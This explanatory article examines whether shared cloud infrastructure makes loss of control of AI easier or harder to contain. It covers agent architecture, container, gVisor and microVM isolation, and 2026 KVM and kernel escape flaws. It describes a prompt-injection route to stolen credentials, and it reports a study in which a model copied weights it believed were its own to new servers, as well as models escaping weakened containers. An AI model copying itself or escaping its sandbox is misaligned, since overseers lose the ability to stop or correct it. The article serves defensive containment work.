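# Cloud computing and the containment of AI: does shared infrastructure make loss of control easier or harder to contain?

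## What there is to contain when AI runs in the cloud

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A customer requests a machine from a provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, gets it within minutes, pays for the time used and gives it back. The provider owns or leases the buildings and processors, and rents the same equipment to many customers at once. Many of the best-known AI systems run on rented machines, and so do many of the programs that those systems write and operate. If one of these systems or programs does things that nobody authorised, it is not obvious whether the shared infrastructure makes it easier or harder to stop.

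The extreme case is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review published in February 2026, uses the term for situations when one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By this definition, an AI system that gains unauthorized access to a server has not caused loss of control if an engineer can stop it by closing an account.

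Other definitions use different thresholds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, set the threshold at the point where the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US in 2025 has a much lower threshold and includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover many ordinary software faults. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, account for this range by sorting events into three grades. "Deviation" is harm that is fairly easy to contain, and it would not count under the safety report's definition. "Bounded" loss of control is great damage that people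 can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. According to the safety report, AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but fell well short of what loss of control would take. That judgement predates the agent incidents of the following summer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, still finds loss of control weakly plausible and advises continuing to monitor the component abilities. The infrastructure matters either way, because many of the barriers that would have to contain a dangerous system also have to contain a merely clumsy one.

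The safety report lists three conditions for loss of control: the AI system has the necessary capabilities, it tends to use them, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Cloud infrastructure mostly affects the opportunity. An AI system with access to a cloud platform may be able to create new computing resources or copy model files out of the platform, while a customer-service chatbot has no opportunity to do either.

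Containment means limiting in advance what an AI system can reach, through barriers, permissions and blocked network connections, and stopping the system if one of those limits fails. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the term only for the second task, arresting an incident already under way by acting on the things an AI system needs in order to run, including data centres, networks and electric power. The framework treats removing the threat as a further step, because a system that has left dormant copies behind could start up again once the restrictions are lifted.

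An arrangement can be good at preventing an AI from escaping but poor at stopping one that has escaped, or the reverse. A computer with no network cable is hard to escape from, but its owner has no special power over wherever an escaped AI goes. A cloud provider has far more barriers that might fail, but it can also turn off far more machines.

### Renting part of a machine

A tenant is one customer of a shared system, or one separately managed workload on it (a single company may run dozens that should be kept isolated from each other). The host is the physical machine that runs tenants' programs. The core of the host's operating system is the kernel, which controls the hardware and separates programs from one another.

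Providers mostly divide up a host using virtual machines or containers. A virtual machine, or VM, is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor creates VMs and keeps them apart. A container is a group of programs that have a restricted view of the machine and share its kernel with everything else there. Containers are lighter and start faster than VMs, but they all depend on that one kernel.

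The control plane is the layer above the individual hosts that creates, configures, authorises and deletes cloud resources. When a customer asks for a virtual machine, the control plane checks the customer's credentials, picks a host with room and starts the machine. It also deletes the machine on request. Even a tenant with a physical machine to itself depends on the same control plane as every other tenant.

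Providers put several tenants on one host, a practice known as co-location, because most programs leave a processor idle most of the time. An online shop, for example, is busy in the evening and quiet at four in the morning. A provider that fills the idle time with other tenants' work earns more from the same hardware. Large AI training runs are an exception because they keep whole rooms of processors busy for weeks. They mainly share networks, storage and the control plane with other tenants.

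### One command, there and back

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line, that it uses to act over many steps. In the cloud, an agent is usually split into several parts that can run in different places. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about the company's hosted agent service, describes these parts.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a piece of software fails its tests. The request goes to the harness, an ordinary program that runs the agent's loop. The harness sends the conversation so far to an inference server, a machine that holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The server computes a text reply, in this case a request to run the tests.

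A model's output has no effect until another program acts on it. The harness now passes the command to the sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code, often on a different host. The sandbox runs the tests and returns the result as text. The harness adds this to a log, sends the longer conversation back to the inference server, and waits for the next command. A single instruction from the user may lead to hundreds of these round trips. The sandbox need not be in the cloud. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the loop in Codex, the company's coding agent, runs on the user's own computer and sends requests to OpenAI's servers for the model's replies.

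Anthropic first built its service with the harness, the log and the sandbox in one container, so if the container failed, the whole session was lost. The design was also insecure, because code written by the model ran alongside the credentials for other services. An attacker who could slip instructions into something the agent read (a prompt injection) only had to get the model to inspect its own environment, and could then use the stolen credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions. In the new design, the harness runs outside the container, and a separate proxy fetches credentials for outside tools from a vault when a tool needs them. The change also made the service faster. The typical wait for an agent's first output fell by roughly 60%, because the model could begin before a container was ready.

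Because of this separation, destroying a sandbox does not by itself stop the agent. If a sandbox dies, the harness reports a failed command to the model, and if the model's next output is to try again, a new sandbox can start. This is a sensible way to recover from a crash. Stopping the harness or refusing to compute any more of the model's replies does stop the agent.

When AI runs in the cloud, an agent can escape its sandbox while the model's weights stay where they are. An escape happens when code inside a sandbox gains access to something the sandbox should keep from it. The agent's commands might then run on another customer's files or on a machine across the internet, but each new command still has to come from the inference server, so whoever runs that server can cut the agent off. Doing so won't stop a script that the agent has already started elsewhere, and stolen credentials might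 let another harness call the same model under a different name.

Containing an agent's actions means limiting the files, services and networks that its commands can reach. The weights are on the inference servers, usually behind separate access controls, and containing them means preventing anyone, including the AI system itself, from copying them out. A copy running elsewhere is the hardest of the three to deal with, because anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and the original developer's harness, logs and off switch no longer apply to it. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so such copies exist from the day of release.

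At the start of 2026, there was little evidence that an AI system could set up a copy of itself without help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks to rent cloud computers. But in at least one laboratory study, a model that had been told certain weights were its own copied them to new servers when it had the chance. Some of this evidence is old. The replication tests charted in the report used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken.

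### Where the computing takes place

Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, on estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. Ownership is not the same as use, and one of the five, Meta, had no cloud business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates of what the leading developers used at the same date, with the power of one Nvidia H100 chip as the unit:

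| Developer | Estimated use, December 2025 | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Mostly Google's own |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Mostly Meta's own, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | Mostly its own |

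The margins are wide (DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million). By the middle estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together account for a little under half of the total for the five, and they own very little of the hardware. All five together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, the systems that rank posts and advertisements, and much else.

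A laboratory's own site is also becoming harder to distinguish from a cloud. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre it had been using for its own models, to its competitor Anthropic. Microsoft rents computing from smaller providers and rents it on to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The large clouds also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, and a developer may lack operational control over the machines involved, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes. Several companies may therefore be able to switch off a given model.

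Revenue is a more recent but less direct measure. Cloud infrastructure brought in $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year before, and AI services made up about a third of it, according to figures from the market analysts Synergy Research Group reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Specialist clouds called "neoclouds" mainly rent out the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI models run on. They are much smaller. CoreWeave, for example, had 2%, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). But they are growing fast. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) puts their combined revenue at $9 billion for the last quarter of 2025, more than triple that of a year earlier.

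These numbers don't show where the sandboxes are. An agent's commands mostly need ordinary processors, which could be in a cloud, an office basement or a laptop. Roy Illsley of the analyst firm Omdia estimates, in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* (2025), that clouds ran 36% of all computing workloads in 2025 and that companies ran an equal share on their own premises. This estimate is the nearest thing to a guide, but a loose one at best because it covers every kind of software.

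### Shared cloud and the alternatives

Whether sharing makes containment easier depends on what the alternative is. There are three realistic ones.

| Arrangement | Who else is on the machine | Who runs the control plane | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud | Other tenants | The provider | The host itself, shared services, the internet unless someone blocks it |
| Dedicated machines in a cloud | No other customer | The provider | Shared services, the internet unless someone blocks it |
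| A company's own data centre | The company's other workloads | The company | The company's internal network, and usually the internet |
| Machines with no outside network | Only what the company puts there | The company, on site | Staff, storage devices that they carry in and out, maintenance equipment |

The top two rows differ almost only in whether other customers share the host, so the gap between them shows the effect of sharing. A company that moves to its own data centre removes the provider, but it also loses the provider's security staff and has to do its own patching and monitoring. Cutting off the outside network closes most of the remaining routes, but it makes an agent much less useful, because the agent can no longer download software or look anything up. Since each command has to come from an inference server, that server must also be inside the isolated network, which puts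 the weights much closer to the untrusted code.

### Easier or harder

The argument that shared cloud infrastructure makes containment easier rests on who runs it and what they can do. A large provider employs people full-time to find and fix flaws. It can also repair its entire fleet, whereas a thousand separate companies would each make the repair on their own schedule, and some might never do so. Records can be kept where the agent can't reach them. In Anthropic's service, a log outside the sandbox holds every model call, command and result, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* states that a whole run can be reconstructed from it. Most importantly, the provider can shut a system down remotely by deleting a virtual machine, closing an account or cutting a network connection. Because a handful of companies own most of the hardware, a government or developer facing an emergency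 would only need to contact a few of them. Gruetzemacher proposes denying an AI system its computing infrastructure as one response to serious incidents, which seems much more feasible with five owners than with fifty thousand.

Shared infrastructure could make containment harder in several ways. On a shared host, a flaw in the barrier between tenants can expose other customers who have nothing to do with the agent and don't know it is there. Large providers also run the same software on huge numbers of machines, so one mistake in a hypervisor or control plane can affect all of them at once. An agent could also escape through the services around its sandbox, which typically include storage, credential systems, software repositories and network gateways, each with settings that someone can get wrong. The control plane commands that let an operator delete an agent's machines would also let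 an agent with the right credentials create more. The safety report places cloud platforms among the critical systems, alongside energy grids and finance, so a provider that shuts down a large part of its service to stop one AI system also cuts off the hospitals, banks and shops that rely on it.

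## How programs are kept apart on one machine

The barriers between tenants on a shared host differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel an untrusted program can reach. The processor runs programs in an unprivileged mode, in which they can calculate and use their own memory but can't touch the disk, the network card or another program's memory. To read a file, for example, a program makes a system call, which switches the processor into a privileged mode and starts code in the kernel. The kernel checks the request, carries it out and returns the result.

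Linux has about 350 system calls, and a mistake in the code behind any of them could let a program do something the kernel should have prevented. The same is true of the commands an agent runs, since a script written by a model makes the same system calls as one written by a person.

### Containers

The host's kernel enforces the barrier around a container. Namespaces let a program see only its own container's processes, files and network interfaces. Control groups limit how much processor time and memory it can use. A system-call filter, known as seccomp in Linux, blocks some calls. According to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the filter matters most for security.

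A strict filter would make containers much safer, but it would break a lot of software. A trivial Linux program needs about 15 system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, needs 224. A provider that accepts any customer's code therefore has to allow most calls. Docker, the best-known container software, blocks only 44 by default, according to *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020). The developers of gVisor, a rival design, describe a program behind such filters as "only one system call away from host compromise".

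The harm a kernel flaw can do depends on who shares the kernel. In the early years of serverless computing (services that run short pieces of customers' code on demand), AWS ran each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine, while Microsoft's Azure ran containers from several customers on one kernel. Anjali and colleagues point out that a kernel flaw could therefore have exposed one customer to another on Azure but not on AWS.

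Containers remain popular because they cost so little: they need no second kernel in memory and run most programs at nearly full speed.

### A second kernel in software

gVisor, which Google developed and released as open source, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is itself an ordinary unprivileged program. It intercepts every system call and handles it in its own code. If a program asks for its process number, for example, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and returns it without any call to the host.

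When a request needs the host, the Sentry makes its own system call, and the untrusted program doesn't directly control which call it makes or what the call contains. In the version that Anjali and colleagues examined, programs could use 237 system calls, but a filter let the Sentry make only 53 to the host, or 68 if it used the host's network code. Each sandbox also has a helper process called the Gofer that gives the Sentry access to files. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Gofer has to open host files for the Sentry unless a setting called directfs is enabled, which lets the Sentry open them itself.

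An attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel to escape, and the two share no code. The Sentry's developers wrote it in Go, a programming language that prevents most of the memory errors behind attacks on kernels. But they had to reimplement Linux, and programs can't use any feature they left out. The hosting company DigitalOcean uses gVisor for its App Platform, and its *gVisor Container Runtime Sandbox* warns that some system calls don't work there.

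### Virtual machines

The processor provides much of the barrier around a virtual machine (VM). Modern server processors have a guest mode with its own privileged and unprivileged levels. The VM's kernel, or guest kernel, runs at the privileged level and handles system calls from programs in the VM, usually without involving the host's kernel. The host's kernel runs outside guest mode and keeps control of the real hardware.

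The processor also separates the VMs' memory. Every program uses virtual addresses, which the processor looks up in tables to find the matching place in memory. For a program in a VM, this lookup has two stages. The guest kernel's tables give an address in what the guest treats as physical memory, and a second set of tables, which only the hypervisor can change, converts this into a location in the machine's actual memory. A hostile guest kernel can rewrite its own tables, but it can't reach another tenant's memory, because the hypervisor's tables contain no entry that leads there.

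The hypervisor has to handle some events, such as when a guest accesses an address with no entry or signals a device. The processor then performs an exit, in which it pauses the guest, saves its state and switches to the hypervisor. The hypervisor handles the event and resumes the guest. To escape, an attacker inside a VM therefore has to find a flaw in the code that handles exits, in the simulated devices or in the processor itself.

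Simulated devices account for most of that code. A guest kernel is written to use devices such as a disk and a network card, so the hypervisor has to simulate them. On Linux, KVM, a part of the host's kernel, manages guest mode and the exits, while a separate program, traditionally QEMU, simulates the devices. QEMU simulates more than 40 devices, from sound cards to USB ports. Agache and colleagues report that it has over 1.4 million lines of code, with another 120,000 in KVM. QEMU can also need up to 270 different system calls, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to reach nearly as much of the host's kernel as a program in a container can.

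Full VMs can run almost any operating system, including Windows and Android, but they typically take seconds to start.

### MicroVMs and the jailer

Kata Containers, a project begun in 2017, gives every container its own lightweight VM. Customers can package their software as containers, and the processor keeps those containers apart. In 2020 Kata still mostly used QEMU to simulate devices.

AWS replaced QEMU with a program called Firecracker. AWS's serverless service, Lambda, had been running each customer's functions as containers inside that customer's VM, and the engineers were unhappy with the security of containers and the difficulty of packing work into fixed-size VMs. They started from crosvm, which Google had written for its Chrome OS laptops, and removed most of it. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code and simulates a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard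 controller. It can't start Windows, and it has no USB, sound or video. AWS has used it for Lambda since 2018, running each copy of a customer's function in its own microVM, with hundreds or thousands of microVMs on a host.

Firecracker runs as an ordinary program on the host, with one process for each microVM. An attacker inside the microVM who found a flaw in a simulated device might take over that process. AWS therefore starts each process inside a second barrier, the jailer, which uses the same mechanisms as a container. The process has no special privileges, can't see the host's other processes, and gets a file system that holds little more than its own program file and the microVM's disk. According to Agache and colleagues, a filter limits the process to 24 system calls and restricts the arguments it can pass to each. Anjali and colleagues counted 36 calls in the version they tested.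 The filter can be this strict because it only has to suit one program, which AWS wrote itself, whereas a filter around a customer's container has to suit whatever the customer runs.

The jailer wouldn't stop an attack on KVM. KVM runs inside the host's kernel, so a guest that exploited it would already be past the filter.

### How much of the host stays exposed

Operators of AI agents often have to choose between gVisor and a microVM, but there is little evidence on which is safer. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor below Kata because gVisor still depends on the host's operating system. Williams, Koller and Lum of IBM argued in *Say Goodbye to Virtualization for a Safer Cloud* (2018) that VMs are safe because they need only simple services from the host, such as access to disk blocks, and not because of virtualisation itself.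 They argued that software can achieve the same safety by moving parts of the kernel into ordinary programs. gVisor's developers add that a simulated device can be more complicated than a system call, and that the program that simulates it often runs without its own sandbox. This is a good objection to QEMU but a weaker one to Firecracker, which simulates few devices and has a jailer to sandbox it.

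Anjali and colleagues tried to measure the exposure by running the same processor, network, memory and file tests under each design and recording which lines of the host's kernel code ran.

| | No isolation | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles the program's system calls | Host kernel | Host kernel | Sentry | Guest kernel |
| System calls open to the host kernel | About 350 | All but 44 | 53 | 36 |
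| Lines of host kernel code that ran | 63,163 | 90,595 | 91,161 | 77,392 |

gVisor used slightly more of the host's kernel than a plain container did, despite having a kernel of its own. Firecracker used less than either but more than a program with no isolation at all. Much of the extra code was in branches of functions that ordinary programs also use. This is a little worrying, because flaws tend to be in code that seldom runs: one study that Agache and colleagues cite found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used paths.

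Still, counting lines probably makes gVisor look worse than it is. Unlike a program in a container, a program in gVisor mostly can't choose what it sends to the host's kernel. The count also doesn't measure how often code runs. In the memory test, the container triggered one of the host's memory functions over a million times, compared with 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 for Firecracker.

There is a fairly strong case for choosing gVisor or a microVM over a plain container. Whether a microVM is better than gVisor depends much more on how well each team has written its code. It is also unclear how either compares with giving an agent narrow permissions and checking each action against them. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with permission systems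 on a shared benchmark.

### One file read and one packet

Suppose that an agent's command reads a file of test results and then sends a packet to a server on the internet.

In a container, the read goes straight to the host's kernel. Its file system code finds the file and checks the page cache, an area of memory that holds recently used file data. If the data isn't there, the kernel's disk driver fetches it. These components also serve the other tenants on the host.

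In gVisor, the read goes to the Sentry, which belongs to this sandbox alone. Either the Gofer has already opened the file and passed the Sentry a handle or, with directfs enabled, the Sentry has opened the file itself. The Sentry uses the handle to make its own read call. From there, the host's file system, page cache and disk driver handle the read as they would for a container. So gVisor protects the host from strange requests, but it doesn't necessarily give each sandbox a private copy of the data, as *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) notes.

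In a Firecracker microVM, the guest kernel has its own file system and page cache. If the data a program wants is in that cache, the host does nothing. Otherwise the guest kernel works out which numbered blocks of its disk it needs, writes a request into a queue in memory and signals the simulated disk, which causes an exit. Firecracker then uses the host's shared file system and disk driver to read the blocks from the disk image, a single large file on the host. AWS chose to pass blocks rather than files because file system code is large and complicated. With blocks, the host never has to interpret the guest's file system, which a malicious guest can corrupt.

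The packet takes a similar route. For a container, the host's kernel builds the packet and passes it through a virtual network interface and a software bridge to the physical card. In gVisor, the Sentry builds it, and the host's kernel checks and forwards it. In a microVM, the guest kernel builds it and puts it in another queue. Firecracker then copies it to a virtual interface on the host, and the host's kernel sends it on.

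None of the three barriers limits where a program can send network traffic. An agent in a well-built microVM with open internet access can still send data to any server on the public internet, or attack it. Restricting egress, the network traffic that leaves an environment, requires separate rules.

### Moving the devices off the processor

On AWS's standard virtual machines, disks and networks are handled by separate cards inside the server instead of the host's main processor. Each card in this design, called Nitro, has its own processor and software. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that a card can present itself as many virtual devices and that the hypervisor assigns some of them to each VM. When a program in the VM reads a file, the guest kernel sends the request directly to a card, which fetches the data. Outgoing packets also go directly from the guest kernel to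 a card. Tenants still share the cards and their software, but that software no longer runs on the same processor as the tenants' own programs.

This leaves the hypervisor with much less to do. It divides up memory and processor time, assigns devices, and starts and stops VMs on instruction from the main card. It has no network code, general-purpose file system or command line, so an intruder who got into it would find few tools and no direct route to AWS's network. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro's components never open outgoing connections in normal operation. They wait for commands and reply to them, so if code in the hypervisor tries to contact a card, the card can reject the attempt and raise an alarm.

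Most of this is AWS's description of its own product. According to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and some of the claims in late 2022 at AWS's request.

In June 2026 AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine, a hypervisor component whose isolation it says it has proved mathematically. The engine is a small piece of code that controls all access to VMs' memory, processor state and devices, and the rest of the hypervisor has to go through it. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a proof that no unauthorised party can read or change a VM's private data. Testing checks a program on particular inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every possible input to a model of the program. This proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a VM, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. The engine runs only on machines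 with AWS's Graviton5 processor. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

Google's main published contribution to keeping programs apart is gVisor, which it uses chiefly in Google Kubernetes Engine, a service for running containers. Google's cloud runs ordinary virtual machines on KVM, and Azure runs them on Microsoft's own hypervisor, Hyper-V.

### A machine without other customers

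A customer can also rent a whole host, so a flaw in the host's kernel or hypervisor does not directly expose other customers. The remaining routes between customers go through the network, the provider's cards and the control plane.

One customer's software could also affect the next customer to rent the same machine. On a "bare metal" machine, which the provider rents out without a hypervisor, the customer's software controls the main processor and might try to alter the firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer. Nitro has a chip on the main circuit board that blocks such changes. It also holds the processor in a reset state at start-up until the main card has checked the firmware.

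A dedicated host changes who is at risk if an agent escapes. An agent that breaks out of its VM ends up on a machine that runs only the workloads of the company that deployed it, so other cloud customers are much less exposed. The company itself may be worse off if it runs its agents on the same host as its customer database.

Keeping tenants on separate machines leaves idle time that co-location would have filled. In 2020 Lambda promised its customers up to ten times the processor time and memory that its hosts had. Such overselling works best when tenants are unrelated, because programs from one company tend to be busy at the same time.

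### What isolation costs

AWS's measurements come from a server with two Intel Xeon Platinum 8175M processors and 384 GB of memory. Firecracker could start a microVM and reach the customer's code in under 125 milliseconds. QEMU took about 50 milliseconds longer with the same cut-down guest kernel. Using the standard Ubuntu kernel instead added 900 milliseconds, partly because it waited for old devices that weren't there. Even 125 milliseconds is too slow for a customer who is waiting, so Lambda keeps spare microVMs already running. It needs about one spare for every eight microVMs it starts per second.

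Firecracker used about 3 MB of memory per microVM on top of the customer's allocation, while QEMU used 131 MB. Lambda's smallest functions have 128 MB, so QEMU would have more than doubled their memory use.

Heavy disk and network use was slower in a Firecracker guest than on the host. The guest could make about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000, although AWS expected to improve this. Its network connection carried around 15 gigabits per second, a third of the host's capacity.

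Anjali and colleagues tested containers, gVisor and Firecracker in early 2020 on a smaller server, with a ten-core Intel Xeon E5-2640 v4. Pure calculation ran equally fast on all of them, since it hardly involves the kernel. A network round trip took 146 microseconds with no isolation, 149 from a container, 319 from gVisor and 371 from Firecracker. On a link of 10 gigabits per second, Firecracker matched the host's speed, but gVisor reached only 0.8 gigabits per second. gVisor was also much slower at opening and writing files, according to a summary of the study by the computing association USENIX (2020). Both gVisor and Firecracker have changed a lot since then. Kata's VMs also reduce its performance. In a web server test in *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), Kata had lower throughput than ordinary containers at almost every file size.

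Stronger isolation can also keep neighbours from slowing down a tenant's program. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program and added a memory-intensive neighbour every ten minutes, up to seven. In an ordinary container, the program slowed down because it and its neighbours were competing for the same locks in the host's kernel. In Firecracker, it was slow just after starting, but then its speed held steady.

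For an agent, most of these delays are too small to notice. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made reading files in sequence 20% to 40% slower, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to produce each reply. *Sandlock* (2026) objects that some agent tools run for only 50 milliseconds at a time, so setting up a new container or microVM for each takes too long by comparison. Keeping one sandbox open for the whole session avoids most of that setup time, but anything harmful left behind by an early command is still there when later ones run.

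### What agents' sandboxes use

Systems that run agents' code use different isolation techniques. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, uses Firecracker, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). The designers of Tracekit Box, a similar system, also chose Firecracker because they judged it the strongest isolation that starts fast enough to give each job its own VM. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, which is for agents on a user's own computer, relies on the operating system's built-in restrictions, so the agent shares a kernel with everything else on that computer. It also sends network traffic through a filter.

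The most detailed account comes from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which runs sandboxes in its own data centre, mainly to train and test agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of about 160 machines that can keep 380,000 sandboxes open at once. An agent's sandbox does nothing while the model works out the next command, and about 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. This makes it very attractive to run many sandboxes on the same machine. A single machine has run 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs, so at those densities a microVM, which is the stronger barrier, takes up about four times as much of a machine as a container.

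DeepSeek uses containers for most programming tasks and microVMs for security work and other cases that need a stronger barrier. It runs the containers inside full VMs, so an agent that breaks out of a container reaches the VM's kernel and the other containers there, but a hypervisor still separates it from the physical machine. Very short tasks run in reused containers, with only a best-effort clean-up between tasks. The researcher's software has to request the right kind of sandbox for each job, and a bad choice could put a dangerous task behind a weak barrier.

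Memory limits how many microVMs fit on a machine. The host and each guest may keep separate copies of the same file data, and a guest doesn't automatically give back memory it no longer uses. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the waste by letting microVMs on one machine share a single copy of common read-only files. AWS advises against sharing files between microVMs in a public cloud, because a program can learn what its neighbours are doing from how quickly shared data loads. DeepSeek has less reason to worry, since all its sandboxes belong to one company. A provider that used the same design for unrelated customers would lose some of the isolation that microVMs provide.

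## How often kernels and hypervisors fail

Flaws that could let a program escape a container are common. Publicly known escapes from virtual machines running on KVM, the hypervisor that most large clouds use, were rare until 2026, when researchers demonstrated at least four within five months.

Containers do worse because a flaw that gives an ordinary program full control of the shared kernel may also let it out of its container. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists several such flaws from 2026, including Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, PinTheft and CIFSwitch. Most can be exploited only under particular conditions. Dirty Frag, for instance, affects systems that let unprivileged users create certain network connections or their own namespaces, according to AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026).

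Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that the security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year and concluded that containers no longer form a security boundary. The count overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers give a vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that might affect security. Most of those bugs wouldn't let an attacker escape a container, though an attacker needs only one that does. In laboratory tests, AI models have also escaped from containers that researchers had deliberately weakened.

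Virtual machines have a better record. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, described an escape through KVM's code for AMD processors. To his knowledge, it was the first public account of a KVM escape that didn't rely on a flaw in an ordinary program such as QEMU. The flaw affected only kernels from version 5.10 up to test releases of 5.12, and Linux's developers fixed it at the end of March 2021. In 2024 Google started kvmCTF, which pays researchers up to $250,000 for a full escape from KVM.

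In June 2026 the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim published ITScape, the first publicly demonstrated KVM escape on ARM processors, and a month later he disclosed a more serious escape.

### Januscape

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) was a flaw in how KVM handles nested virtualisation (running one VM inside another). The inner VM needs a third stage of address lookup on top of the processor's usual two, so KVM combines some of the tables in software. The code that does this, the shadow MMU, could wrongly record which memory served which purpose. The flaw dated from August 2010 and affected Intel and AMD machines, according to The Hacker News (2026).

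An attacker needed root (full administrator rights) inside a VM on a host that offered nested virtualisation. Anyone who rents a VM normally has root in it. Nested virtualisation is optional, but customers need it to run microVMs inside a rented VM, so people building sandboxes for agents are quite likely to ask for it.

Kim's public demonstration crashes the host, which takes down every other tenant's VM on it. He withheld a second version, which he says runs code on the host as root. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid the full $250,000. That sum is for complete escapes, so Google presumably saw the second version work. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026) reports that Kim considered public clouds such as Google's and Amazon's particularly exposed if they offered nested virtualisation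 to untrusted customers.

Linux's developers added a one-line fix to the main version of the kernel on 19 June 2026 and released corrected stable versions on 4 July. Operators who couldn't update straight away could turn off nested virtualisation.

The flaw probably lasted 16 years because so few people used the code. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that most VMs use the processor's own address lookup and never use the shadow MMU. Once researchers started looking there, they kept finding flaws. Linux's developers had already fixed a related one in May, and in August Kim disclosed Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561), another escape through the shadow MMU. It also required nested virtualisation and control of the guest's kernel, according to a separate article in The Hacker News (2026).

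### PwnEscape

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) was in the host kernel's networking code, which handles packets leaving a microVM, not in the hypervisor. The guest can leave some of the packet preparation to the host, and the kernel didn't check the guest's instructions carefully enough. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the kernel's developers traced the mistake to Linux 2.6.27, from 2008, which makes it even older than Januscape.

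To use the flaw, an attacker had to be running code in a VM whose network traffic went through the host's kernel by the usual route, so nobody could exploit it just by sending packets to a server over the internet. Accounts differ on whether the attacker also needed special rights inside the VM. The Linux team rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE rated it 8.8 because they assumed the attacker needed some rights, according to iTnews. The need for rights hardly matters in a cloud, because customers usually have full rights in their own VMs.

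Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found the flaw during a contest run by Vercel, a hosting company that sells sandboxes for agents' code. Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total between 18 August and 1 September, with a maximum of $50,000 per report, which Yibelo received. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that the bounty notice described an escape that allowed reading, changing and running code in other tenants' sandboxes. But the researchers publicly showed full control of a host only in their own laboratory, and on Vercel's production machines they showed only that they could read some of the host's memory, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*.

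In the full demonstration, Firecracker ran as root and without its jailer. iTnews points out that production systems aren't meant to run this way. The jailer would have greatly limited what an attacker could do after taking over Firecracker. But it may offer less protection than this suggests, because the host kernel enforces those limits, and the researchers also reported making controlled changes to that kernel's memory. Nobody has publicly shown the full escape with the jailer in place.

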